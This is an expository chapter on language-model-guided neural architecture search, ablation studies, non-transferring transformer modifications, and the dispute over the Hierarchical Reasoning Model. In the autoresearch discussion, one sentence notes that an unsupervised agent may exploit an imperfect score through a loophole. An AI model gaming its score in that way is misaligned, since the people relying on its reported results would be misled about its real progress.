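The best-known search of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025 and has also used on its own computing systems. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, describe the loop that it broadly shares with later systems such as the open-source ShinkaEvolve:

1. Choose some programs from the earlier attempts, favouring high scores but also variety.
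2. Show them to a language model and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new program and score the result automatically.
4. Store the program with its score, and begin again.

One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A solution is a list of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The language model writes programs that produce such lists, and a short test checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586. Its preference for variety among programs helps keep copies of one early success from taking over the population, as they did in Mitchell and colleagues' genetic algorithm.

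Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in 2026, is much simpler. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) works on a single training script of about 630 lines (*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, 2026). The script contains a small GPT, its learning rule and the training loop, and the agent may change any of it. Each version trains for exactly five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. If the score falls, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent may not change the file that computes the score, and a person writes the agent's instructions in a third file. At twelve trials an hour, the agent can complete nearly a hundred overnight.

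The agent can invent new mechanisms as well as adjust existing settings. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) adds to *autoresearch* a statistical model that predicts which changes are worth trying, and this model has to gain new variables when the agent invents a mechanism that the old ones can't describe. But the five-minute limit on training means that a change can succeed only if it lets the network process more text in that time or learn more from each piece. A component that helps only in long training runs will therefore look like a failure.

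Loops like this work on other problems too. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* started with a program that gave no answers and asked agents to build one that matches written text to recordings of Quran recitation. On held-out data, the best result did about ten times better than a system that people had refined for months, and it has replaced that system in a working application. The same study warns that the score was imperfect and open to exploitation, and an agent that makes hundreds of unsupervised decisions has many chances to find a loophole. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a similar loop improved all three training programs it started from, and people chose none of the trials after the initial set-up.

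### ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve

The largest published architecture search guided by a language model looked for designs for linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A research group built ASI-Arch for this purpose and later extended it. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes the extended system and reports 1,773 rounds of search, which produced 1,350 candidates. Of these, 105 beat DeltaNet, the human design from which the search began.

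The researchers first filled a knowledge store with about 150 entries taken from 100 papers on efficient sequence processing. In each round, the system picks a parent from its ten best designs so far, adds other examples from the best 50, and retrieves relevant entries from the store. A language model then writes a complete new attention layer and explains the idea behind it. Before training, another model checks that the computation required does not grow with the square of the text's length and that the layer has no access to the words it is supposed to predict. Further checks repair crashes and reject near-copies of earlier ideas. After training, an "analyzer" turns the logs into a short report for later rounds.

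The search used three sizes of network:

- About 20 million weights and a billion tokens of text for exploration, with ten tests of 500 questions each.
- About 340 million weights, with the same amount of text, for the most promising designs.
- About 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens for five designs, which the researchers picked to represent different approaches.

The exploration score combined the training loss, the test results and another language model's opinion of each design's complexity, efficiency and originality.

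In October 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT covered ASI-Arch under the headline *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* ("AI independently developed 105 neural network architectures"). The article's counts match those of Xu and colleagues, so it almost certainly describes the same experiments rather than a replication. It also reports that about 150 designs went on to the middle stage, that the project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and that the researchers used the same principles to improve three other families of model.

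The search succeeded about once in every 17 of its 1,773 rounds, or four bits. *AutoML-Zero*'s problem was far harder because it began with an empty program, whereas this search began with a strong design and counted any improvement as a success. The improvements were small, as the average accuracy of the 1.3-billion-weight models shows.

| Design | Eight tests used in the search | Six held-out tests | All 14 tests |
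|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The main claim is that the best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. But about nine-tenths of the 0.97 comes from the eight tests that guided the search. On the six held-out tests, the same design gained only 0.25 points, and the five designs gained 0.29 on average. One of them did slightly worse than DeltaNet.

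Differences this small are hard to tell from noise, since Xu and colleagues give only one score per design, without error ranges. A human-designed variant called Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet overall, and 0.47 points of that gap came from a single test of yes-or-no questions.

Choosing the best of many noisy results makes the problem worse. A network that answers about half of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of 2.2 points on that test, and the average of eight such tests has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If all 1,350 candidates were exactly as good as DeltaNet, the luckiest would still appear about 3.3 standard errors better, or 2.6 points, which is well over twice the winner's gain.

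The later stages correct for much of this, because they train the designs again at a new size. Of the 150 or so designs that reached the middle stage, 105 beat DeltaNet. If the designs had been no better than DeltaNet, about 75 should have beaten it by luck, so the search very probably found some real improvements. But we would also expect 105 successes if 60 of the designs were reliably better and the other 90 had even odds. And if the researchers trained DeltaNet only once at that size, an unlucky run would have made every design look better by comparison.

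All five final designs also predicted text from Wikipedia better than DeltaNet did, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The best design reduced perplexity from 17.00 to 15.77. The search therefore found better sequence layers, although the gain in accuracy on new tasks was probably a fraction of a point.

All five designs split the input among several paths, such as a short-range filter and DeltaNet's long-range memory, and learn gates that decide how much each path contributes. They are more complicated than DeltaNet, but their parts are all of kinds that researchers already knew. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7 percent of all the designs to the knowledge store, 38.2 percent to the system's own earlier results, and 10.1 percent to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, only 6.6 percent (about seven) came from neither source. Ideas from the system's own experiments succeeded somewhat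 more often (about 6.9 percent) than ideas from papers (about 5.6 percent), and original ideas succeeded least often (about 3.9 percent).

The researchers tested how much the knowledge store mattered by removing it, but they did this on the circle-packing problem rather than on architectures, with three runs of each version. Without the store, the search improved slowly at first, then jumped and kept improving. Without the analyzer, it started well and then stalled for a long time. This suggests that written knowledge mainly saves time when trials are quick, though it might matter much more when each trial takes hours.

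The same system also searched for a learning rule. It started from GRPO, a human-designed rule that trains language models by comparing several answers to the same question, and ran for 300 rounds. Ten rules beat GRPO in small tests, and three also beat it across all subjects in a model with 14 billion weights. The best raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 20 to 31.67 percent, or by 3.5 questions on average. In a third search, the system improved methods for cleaning training text, which raised the average score of a 3-billion-weight model by 3.96 points. Better data seems to have helped considerably more than a better attention layer did, although the tests were different, so the gains are not strictly comparable.

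### A language model and an ordinary search together

Jeong and colleagues designed AgentNAS, mentioned earlier, to find out which part of the work a language model does well. The model first proposes up to 160 architectures, at most eight at a time, and receives each batch's results before proposing the next. The system fully trains the best eight and keeps the one that performs best on validation data. The language model then turns this architecture into a search space by dividing it into up to 20 slots and writing up to eight alternatives for each, which allows at most 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations. Finally, the evolutionary method used to find AmoebaNet tries up to 160 of these combinations.

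On 11 of the 17 tasks, the complete system beat all the published results in the comparison, including those of networks that experts had designed for the data. The language model's own best design, before the last phase, had already done so on 10. For seven of the tasks, the model knew the shapes of the inputs and outputs and how the score worked, but not what the data represented, and the task was called TASK_X. It could examine the data, but it identified them in only one case, the chess positions. Its success therefore did not depend on remembering a published network for a familiar problem.

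The designs did not come straight from the model's memory. The model could propose sensible changes, but it needed the results of many trials to choose among them. On five of the six tasks that Jeong and colleagues studied closely, the first design that ran was worse than the best published one. For CIFARTile, where guessing gives an error of 75 percent, the first design had an error of 69.64 percent, and the model's best proposal reduced this to 11.20 percent. When the researchers kept the first architecture and let the model improve only its training settings, the error fell only to 57.23 percent.

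After a while, the language model's proposals stopped improving. Jeong and colleagues then compared using the remaining trials for evolution with asking the model for more designs. Switching to evolution gave a better network on several combinations of task and language model. They explain that a language model treats each architecture as a fresh proposal, while an ordinary search systematically recombines parts. Evolution added gates and small filters over neighbouring squares to a chess network built as a plain transformer.

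The main results come from one run per task. The researchers repeated six tasks ten times each, with these average errors:

| Task | Language model alone | With evolution added | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.42 | 45.21 | 48.23 |
| CIFARTile | 10.34 | 9.09 | 7.72 |
| Chesseract | 36.59 | 34.59 | 31.17 |
| NinaPro | 8.10 | 8.21 | 6.37 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | 0.008 |
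| Language | 1.64 | 2.10 | 2.08 |

Evolution gave a statistically significant gain on only the first three tasks. The repeats also weaken the headline results. On Spherical, the single run's error of 38.71 was more than nine points lower than the best published network's, but the average across repeats is only three points lower. On Language, the complete system's single run reached 0.49 percent, but its average is no better than the published result.

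In the last phase, random search did about as well as evolution, with each winning on three of the six tasks. The choice of search space mattered far more. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28 percent after 160 trials in the space the language model had built, compared with 69.10 percent after 1,000 trials in einspace. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that a clever search algorithm adds little when experts have built the search space, and here the language model built it instead.

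However, it did not always do that job well. For Darcy Flow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled the most important slots with alternatives that all mixed information in the same way, so evolution had no meaningfully different options to test. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, found better starting designs than Sonnet on two tasks but wrote faulty alternatives for the slots, and evolution then made five of its six networks worse. All the tasks were also small enough for the networks to be trained on one GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory.

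### Ten weeks with a single agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent a design problem and recorded everything it did for about ten weeks. Vision transformers normally use attention to compare different places in an image. The agent could use attention only between channels, the separate features that a network computes across the whole image. The researchers chose this restriction because most published recipes would not apply.

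The agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one change at a time, in about 150 training jobs that used 2,400 GPU-hours. It chose the ideas, wrote the code and interpreted the results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 percent, a gain of 26.92 points. The first idea, adding a small two-layer network after each attention layer, accounted for 21.41 of these points, or 79.5 percent. Every ordinary transformer has such a network. Adding it was a sensible repair to a weak starting design, but almost anyone who knew the field would have thought of it.

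Progress then slowed sharply. Four of the first six ideas succeeded, with an average gain of 5.71 points. Five of the next seven succeeded, with an average gain of 0.32. Only six of the 29 after that succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17. The agent kept proposing plausible adjustments without detecting that this kind had stopped working. Progress resumed when people gave the agent access to research papers and permission to make larger changes to the code. The share of its ideas that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent. Accuracy rose from 95.10 to 96.59 percent, removing nearly a third of the remaining errors.

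Safdar and Saadeldin list every intervention they made:

| Stage | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 (CIFAR-10) | Set the question, the constraints, the computing budget and the working procedure |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to stop after submitting a job instead of checking the queue |
| After 42 ideas | Opened access to papers and code, required the agent to ground its ideas in them, and allowed code changes |
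| Start of phase 2 (CIFAR-100) | Allowed a larger network, chose a harder dataset, and told the agent to retune the training |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| During phase 2 | Made the agent read its full log at the start of each session, and introduced a summary of its findings |
| End of phase 2 | Demanded bold ideas and a check of their novelty, and suggested five directions |
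| Start of phase 3 (ImageNet) | Changed the main test again |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project after 18 more ideas |

Several of these interventions shaped the research considerably, although nobody told the agent which experiment to run next. The agent eventually tried versions of all five suggested directions. People also decided when a line of work was exhausted, which the agent had failed to do on its own. In the last phase, only two of its 18 ideas succeeded, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.65 to 77.91 percent.

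This was one run of one agent on one problem, and several things changed when the stall ended, so we can't tell how much the papers contributed. The run is also more evidence that proxy tests can mislead, because three training decisions reversed when the agent moved to the larger network and the harder dataset. For example, blending pairs of training images hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 but helped on CIFAR-100.

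### Why keep-or-revert is greedy

The agent had to follow the same rule as *autoresearch*, which keeps a change only if it raises the score. Such a search is greedy, meaning it takes whatever improvement is available now and never accepts a lower score to reach a higher one later. *RoboPhD* (2026), which adapts *autoresearch* to other tasks, also describes its decisions as greedy.

Suppose the current design scores 90, change A or change B alone reduces the score to 89, and the two together would raise it to 93. The agent tries A and reverts it, then tries B and reverts it, rejecting both halves of a real improvement. The digital organisms that Lenski and colleagues studied could make such improvements because a program with a harmful mutation sometimes survived long enough to acquire the next one. The agent's rule is as strict as the one followed by the hill climbers in the Royal Road experiments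 that moved only when the score rose, and those never reached the goal.

A language model could avoid the trap by proposing A and B together, which is the advantage Yudkowsky expected human designers to have over evolution. The procedure in the ten-week study ruled this out by allowing only one change per experiment, so that the cause of each result would be clear. AlphaEvolve's loop is less restrictive because it also stores unsuccessful programs and can return to them.

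Safdar and Saadeldin think the procedure caused most, but not all, of the agent's caution. After a bold idea had failed, the agent proposed several safe ones in a row even though it was free to be bold again. Late in the project, it recommended in its notes a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation on the current design. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest developing several designs in parallel and reserving some trials for long shots, but they haven't yet tested either remedy.

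### Search algorithm or search space

When one of these systems succeeds, the success could be due to the loop, the language model, the problem's formulation or the hints in the instructions. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) observes that the contribution of a built-in research procedure is hard to separate from the agent's ability. Gideoni, Risi and Gal separated some of these influences by comparing ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, with two very simple methods.

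The first method asks a language model for about 2,000 independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for 20 programs, shows the model three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again. Neither method favours high-scoring programs while it searches. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. The second method did better than ShinkaEvolve on four problems, equally well on two and worse on three. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the ranking could easily change, but its extra machinery brought no clear benefit.

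The result was similar outside mathematics. The second method beat AIDE, a system built for data-science competitions, on six of ten contests, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems. (Their tests on scaffolds belong to a later section.)

These methods are "random" in a much weaker sense than the random searches of the previous section, because every program comes from Gemini 2.5, which already encodes a great deal of knowledge about optimisation. Simple sampling clearly failed on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. Both simple methods found arrangements with 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one with 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and it is unclear which of these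 explains its lead.

The most informative experiment changed the problem's formulation. In one of the nine problems, A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which a function f is never negative. For every suitable f, the product of A(f) and the same quantity for its Fourier transform is at least some constant C. Nobody knows C exactly, but any particular f gives an upper limit on it, and the aim is to bring that limit down. Earlier mathematicians had built f from standard polynomials H:

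f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²)

They allowed four of the coefficients αₙ to differ from zero, and found a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same set of functions and reached 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods stopped at the same value, presumably because no function in this set gives a lower one. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the polynomials so that the computer could handle them accurately. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The changes lowered the limit by 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching the original set.

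They also restricted the search space by forbidding circles with a radius above 0.1 in the packing problem, and every method ended with the same lower sum, 2.514. It seems that almost any competent search will find the best solution in a small space, and that only a better space allows a better result. In these experiments people supplied the better space, but AgentNAS let the language model build the space, with good results on some tasks.

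Results also depend on hints in the instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for circle packing include advice about the likely arrangement and the best optimisation method. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this advice and in one of three without it. Three runs are very few, but the experiment shows how easily knowledge written into the instructions could be mistaken for the skill of the search. Xu and colleagues report that ASI-Evolve solved the same problem in 17 rounds, against 460 for a rival system, OpenEvolve. The two systems used different language models, and one also had a store of prepared knowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence about the loop itself.

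### Whether the literature counts as human insight

None of these experiments removed human knowledge from the search. When Xu and colleagues took away their knowledge store, the language model still had what it had learned in training, which probably included many of the same ideas. A proper test would train a model only on text from before some important invention, such as attention, and see whether its search found the invention. Gideoni and colleagues come a little closer, because Gemini 2.5's training data end in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. The model could not have memorised those results, but it knew the mathematics that leads up to them.

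Whether this knowledge disqualifies the search depends on the question. If the question is whether a search can produce intelligence without human insight, the literature has to count as human input, because people needed decades of failed experiments to produce it. On this view, the five designs from the linear-attention search are mostly human work that a machine refined.

A human researcher also learns from the literature, though, and we don't usually say that earlier authors designed her network. If the question is whether people must keep supplying insight, it seems fairer to treat published knowledge as a starting point that both people and machines have. By that standard the searches have had some modest successes. The agent in the ten-week study twice tried dividing channel attention among several "heads", as transformers for images normally do. Both times it found that one head worked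 better, and it followed that evidence over the usual practice. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that earlier work had reached a similar conclusion, and they leave open whether such rediscoveries come from judgement or from patterns in the training data.

The search takes most of the design from the literature and has to find only the few bits that the language model could not predict. If general intelligence requires only a new arrangement of published components, and even partial versions of that arrangement score better than existing systems, a few thousand well-chosen trials might be enough. But if it depends on a component that nobody has described, and specifying that component takes 100 bits that the model can predict no better than chance, the search is back to about 10^30 trials.

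## Experiments that remove or replace parts of a network

Researchers can test which parts an existing network needs, though nobody can yet do this with a general intelligence. In an experiment called an ablation, they remove or replace one part, train the new version in the same way, and compare the scores. A lower score means the part was contributing something, while an unchanged score means only that the network did not need it on that test with all the other parts in place.

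The condition about the other parts matters because parts interact. Here is an invented example with two parts, A and B.

| Network | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 60 |
| A only | 60 |
| B only | 60 |
| Both parts | 75 |

Someone who adds the parts one at a time to the bare network will conclude that both are useless. Someone who removes them one at a time from the full network will conclude that each is worth 15 points, or 30 in total, although the two together add only 15. The usual measure of an interaction is the score with both parts, minus the two scores with one part, plus the score with neither:

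75 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 15

If the contributions of two parts of a network simply added up, removing both would lower the score by the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This fails when either part can do the other's work. Suppose a network scores 75 with parts A and B, 75 with only one of them, and 60 with neither. Removing either part alone doesn't lower the score, but a researcher who removes both on that evidence loses 15 points. Testing every combination would reveal all such effects, but 20 parts have 2^20, or about a million, combinations.

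The other weakness of ablations is that researchers usually run them, like proxy tests, on small networks. A part that keeps training stable in a very deep network may have no effect in a shallow one, so an ablation there would make it look useless.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer is a stack of nearly identical blocks. He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, write the usual block as two steps:

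H = X + Attention(Norm(X))

Y = H + MLP(Norm(H))

X is a table of numbers with one row for each token. As in *microgpt*, attention moves information between tokens, and then a two-layer network (the MLP) processes each token. Norm (normalisation) rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, which helps keep them from growing or shrinking too much over many blocks. The "X +" and "H +" are skip connections, which add the input of each calculation to its result, so that each step only has to learn a correction.

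Attention itself has several parts. Three sets of weights turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which form the tables Q, K and V. The layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

where d is the length of a query. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The mask M blocks tokens that come later in the text. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Each token receives the weighted average of the values. Several "heads" do this in parallel, and a last set of weights, the projection, combines their results.

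### Published improvements that did not carry over

By 2021 researchers had published many improvements to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase at Google. They compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million weights on general text prediction, three other language tasks and translation from English to German. They held the training settings fixed and kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly equal.

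Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a better activation function, or made the network larger or slower, or came from the same codebase the team used. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had found starting from the original design, was among the architectures that generally did poorly. Narang and colleagues suspected that many published gains depended on details of the original code. Mistakes in reimplementing the changes are a less likely explanation, since the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its work, and all six who replied said it was correct.

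Fixed settings might still have put some designs at a disadvantage, so the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. According to a later study, 23 of the configurations did worse than the standard design.

That study, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger networks. Its 20 designs include the unmodified baseline, so it tested 19 changes or combinations of changes. Each network had 1.2 billion weights, was trained on the same 23 billion tokens, and was evaluated on the same 12 tests. Three runs of the baseline that differed only in their random seed scored 48.15, 48.20 and 48.53 percent, a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

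Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six did worse than it by more than two, and seven were within two. But with 19 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62 percent. After correcting for this, only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant. The table shows some of the results, including those from networks with 3 billion weights.

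| Change | What it does | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets weak attention weights to zero | 49.22 | 50.84 |
| HybridNorm | Moves the MLP's normalisation | 48.96 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | 48.82 | 51.29 |
| Selective Attention | Plays down distracting tokens | 48.74 | 50.97 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different activation function | 48.63 | 51.58 |
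| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | 48.52 | 51.08 |
| Baseline | | 48.29 | 49.89 |
| AttnRes | Replaces skips with attention to earlier layers | 42.18 | 43.22 |
| Sigmoid Attention | Replaces softmax | 32.17 | 31.87 |

Even Softpick's lead is less certain than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. When Zhao and colleagues compared three Softpick runs with three baseline runs, the probability of a gap that large arising by luck was 0.0053. Correcting for 19 tests raises this to about 0.10, which is not statistically significant. But all seven of the promising changes that finished training at the larger size also beat the baseline there. The team trained the baseline only once at that size, so an unlucky run may explain some of the changes' lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

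The ranking also changed in the larger networks, where Softpick fell from first place to sixth and QK-Norm with GeGLU rose from seventh to first. HybridNorm failed in all three attempts, at about the same point in training each time. Small networks were therefore a reasonable guide to which changes were harmful, but a poor one for picking the best. AttnRes did badly at both sizes, although its inventors reported gains in a much larger model. Either it needs that scale or the inventors' version differed in some important way.

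Some components also appear to interact. Selective Attention and QK-Norm added 0.45 and 0.53 points separately but only 0.23 together, an interaction of −0.75. This estimate combines the noise of four scores, so it is only about twice its standard error. Interactions are harder to measure than single effects, which is one reason researchers seldom report them.

Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4 percent higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower. An automated search like *autoresearch*, which scores designs by how well they predict text, would have rated it only slightly worse than the baseline despite the drop in accuracy.

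### How much of the block can go

He and Hofmann asked which parts of the block they could remove without slowing down training. They began with the skip connection around attention, in a network of 18 blocks trained to predict computer code. Deleting only this connection makes the tokens harder to tell apart with each block they pass through. Modifying the attention formula so that each token starts out attending mainly to itself prevents this, but the network still learned much more slowly.

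Next, He and Hofmann removed the value and projection weights, so that attention mixed the tokens without first transforming them. This restored nearly all the lost speed. The network finished with a loss of 1.178 without these weights, compared with 1.194 when it could train them. With the skip connection back in place, the network did better with the trainable weights. An ablation that removed one part at a time, or a search that reverted every harmful change, would therefore have kept both the skip connection and the weights, even though the network could do without both. He and Hofmann avoided this mistake with the help of a theory of how signals pass through an untrained network, though they also needed experiments.

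The researchers removed the other skip connection by running attention and the MLP side by side instead of in sequence. A model trained to fill in missing words scored 78.3 on a set of language tasks with the simplified block and 78.9 with the standard one, a difference within the noise. The simplified version had 101 million weights instead of 120 million and was 16 percent faster. Normalisation was harder to remove, because networks without it sometimes failed when the researchers adapted them to new tasks. The experiments covered only models of 100 to 300 million weights. The changes mostly saved weights and hardly shortened the written design, since the simplified block needs its own attention formula and carefully chosen starting values.

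*Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves that, in certain transformers without normalisation, one can remove the query weights and adjust the rest so that the outputs stay identical. The proof does not show that training would find those adjusted weights. The paper also cites evidence that vision transformers fail catastrophically without the skip connection around attention, but suffer only modest harm without the one around the MLP. He and Hofmann found the MLP's connection harder to remove once they had compensated for the loss of the other, so which part seems indispensable depends on what else the researcher changes.

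### Attention, linear attention and hybrids

Replacing attention altogether is a more drastic test. Standard attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention needs less computation on long texts because it summarises the earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. But a memory of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B sequences of earlier tokens, so it must eventually lose details that standard attention could still look up.

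Hybrid models use both kinds. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) writes the output of layer l as

m_l × full attention + (1 − m_l) × linear attention

where m_l is 1 for the layers that keep full attention and 0 for the rest. The purpose of keeping some full attention is to preserve the ability to retrieve information from long texts. This resembles the case of two parts that can do each other's work: most layers can give up full attention as long as a few keep it. The choice of layers is a search problem too, since there are 134,596 ways to keep full attention in 6 layers out of 24.

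*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reported a controlled comparison of different kinds of linear attention. For each kind, it compared a standard transformer with networks that had 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear layers for every full-attention layer, and with an entirely linear network. The smaller networks had 340 million weights and were trained on 20 billion tokens of text, and the larger ones had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The tests covered both recall and general language understanding. Testing recall is essential for a fair comparison because it is the ability that linear attention is most likely to lose, and short multiple-choice questions barely use it. Xu and colleagues' search showed that differences between kinds of linear attention can be very small.

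### The dispute over the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence announced a small network with a new part that was apparently much more important. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that transformers reason poorly because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. Their model, HRM, has two modules based on the fast and slow rhythms of the brain. The low-level module updates its state several times, then the high-level module updates once, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop feeds the result back in for further refinement, up to 16 times. During training, the network receives a correction after every pass through this loop.

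HRM has 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples per task, which the researchers multiplied by rotating grids, swapping colours and so on. It scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent. The paper had no table of ablations, so readers could not tell which part was responsible for HRM's score.

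*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reports that HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, which used more computation, and that may explain some of the gap. The outer loop had a much larger effect. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

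Most of that benefit came during training. A network trained with 16 passes but limited to one on the test beat a network trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. ARC Prize also found that HRM identifies each puzzle by a number and cannot attempt one whose number was not in its training data. When it trained only on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31 percent. The model never saw the test answers, but training on examples from the same puzzles falls short of general reasoning.

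In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the loops and dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network. It holds a current answer and working notes, updates the notes six times, then revises the answer. The paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. The table shows her comparison, with scores in percent.

| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
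|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass network | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

To find out what had improved the Sudoku score, Jolicoeur-Martineau restored HRM's features to the better version of TRM one at a time:

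| Feature restored | Sudoku score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| HRM's method of deciding when to stop | 86.1 | 1.3 |
| Two separate networks | 82.4 | 5.0 |
| No averaging of weights during training | 79.9 | 7.5 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5 | 7.9 |
| Attention | 74.7 | 12.7 |
| Fewer repetitions | 73.7 | 13.7 |
| Corrections that reach only the last two updates | 56.5 | 30.9 |

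The change in the last row matters most. HRM corrected only the last two steps of its inner calculation, while TRM sends the correction back through a full round of updates. But the losses in the table add up to 79.0 points, though HRM and TRM differ by only 32.4, so the parts interact too strongly to give each a fixed share of the credit.

The two sets of ablations also seem to conflict on the value of the inner loop. ARC Prize found that it added little, while it helped TRM a great deal on Sudoku. One likely reason is that HRM trained its inner loop badly. An ablation tests only one version of a part, so it can show little benefit from an idea that would help if implemented well.

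Later work mostly supports the case against the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that HRM did about as well with only its low-level module. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a transformer that refines a single state 16 times, and it solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. They also erased the high-level state of a trained HRM at every step, which cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. That network therefore relied on its high-level state, but this does not contradict the other results, because a trained network may depend on a part that a different network, trained without it, does not need.

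Most of the gain on ARC therefore came from repeated refinement, together with training at each pass. Voting also helped. Both models answer many altered copies of a puzzle and choose the most common answer, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) traces part of TRM's score to this. Other systems have since far surpassed both models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 94.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for a combination of three large commercial models that write and check programs.

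### When many designs perform alike

If most sensible arrangements of good parts perform about equally well, a search will soon find a good one, as random search did among image networks. Finding a better one is much harder. To detect a real difference of δ points four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent threshold, one needs roughly

16 × (σ / δ)²

training runs of each design, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the 0.21 points that Zhao and colleagues measured, a difference of half a point takes about three runs, but a tenth of a point takes about 70. Each of their runs took 16 hours on eight processors, so 70 runs would keep such a machine busy for 47 days, for a single candidate.

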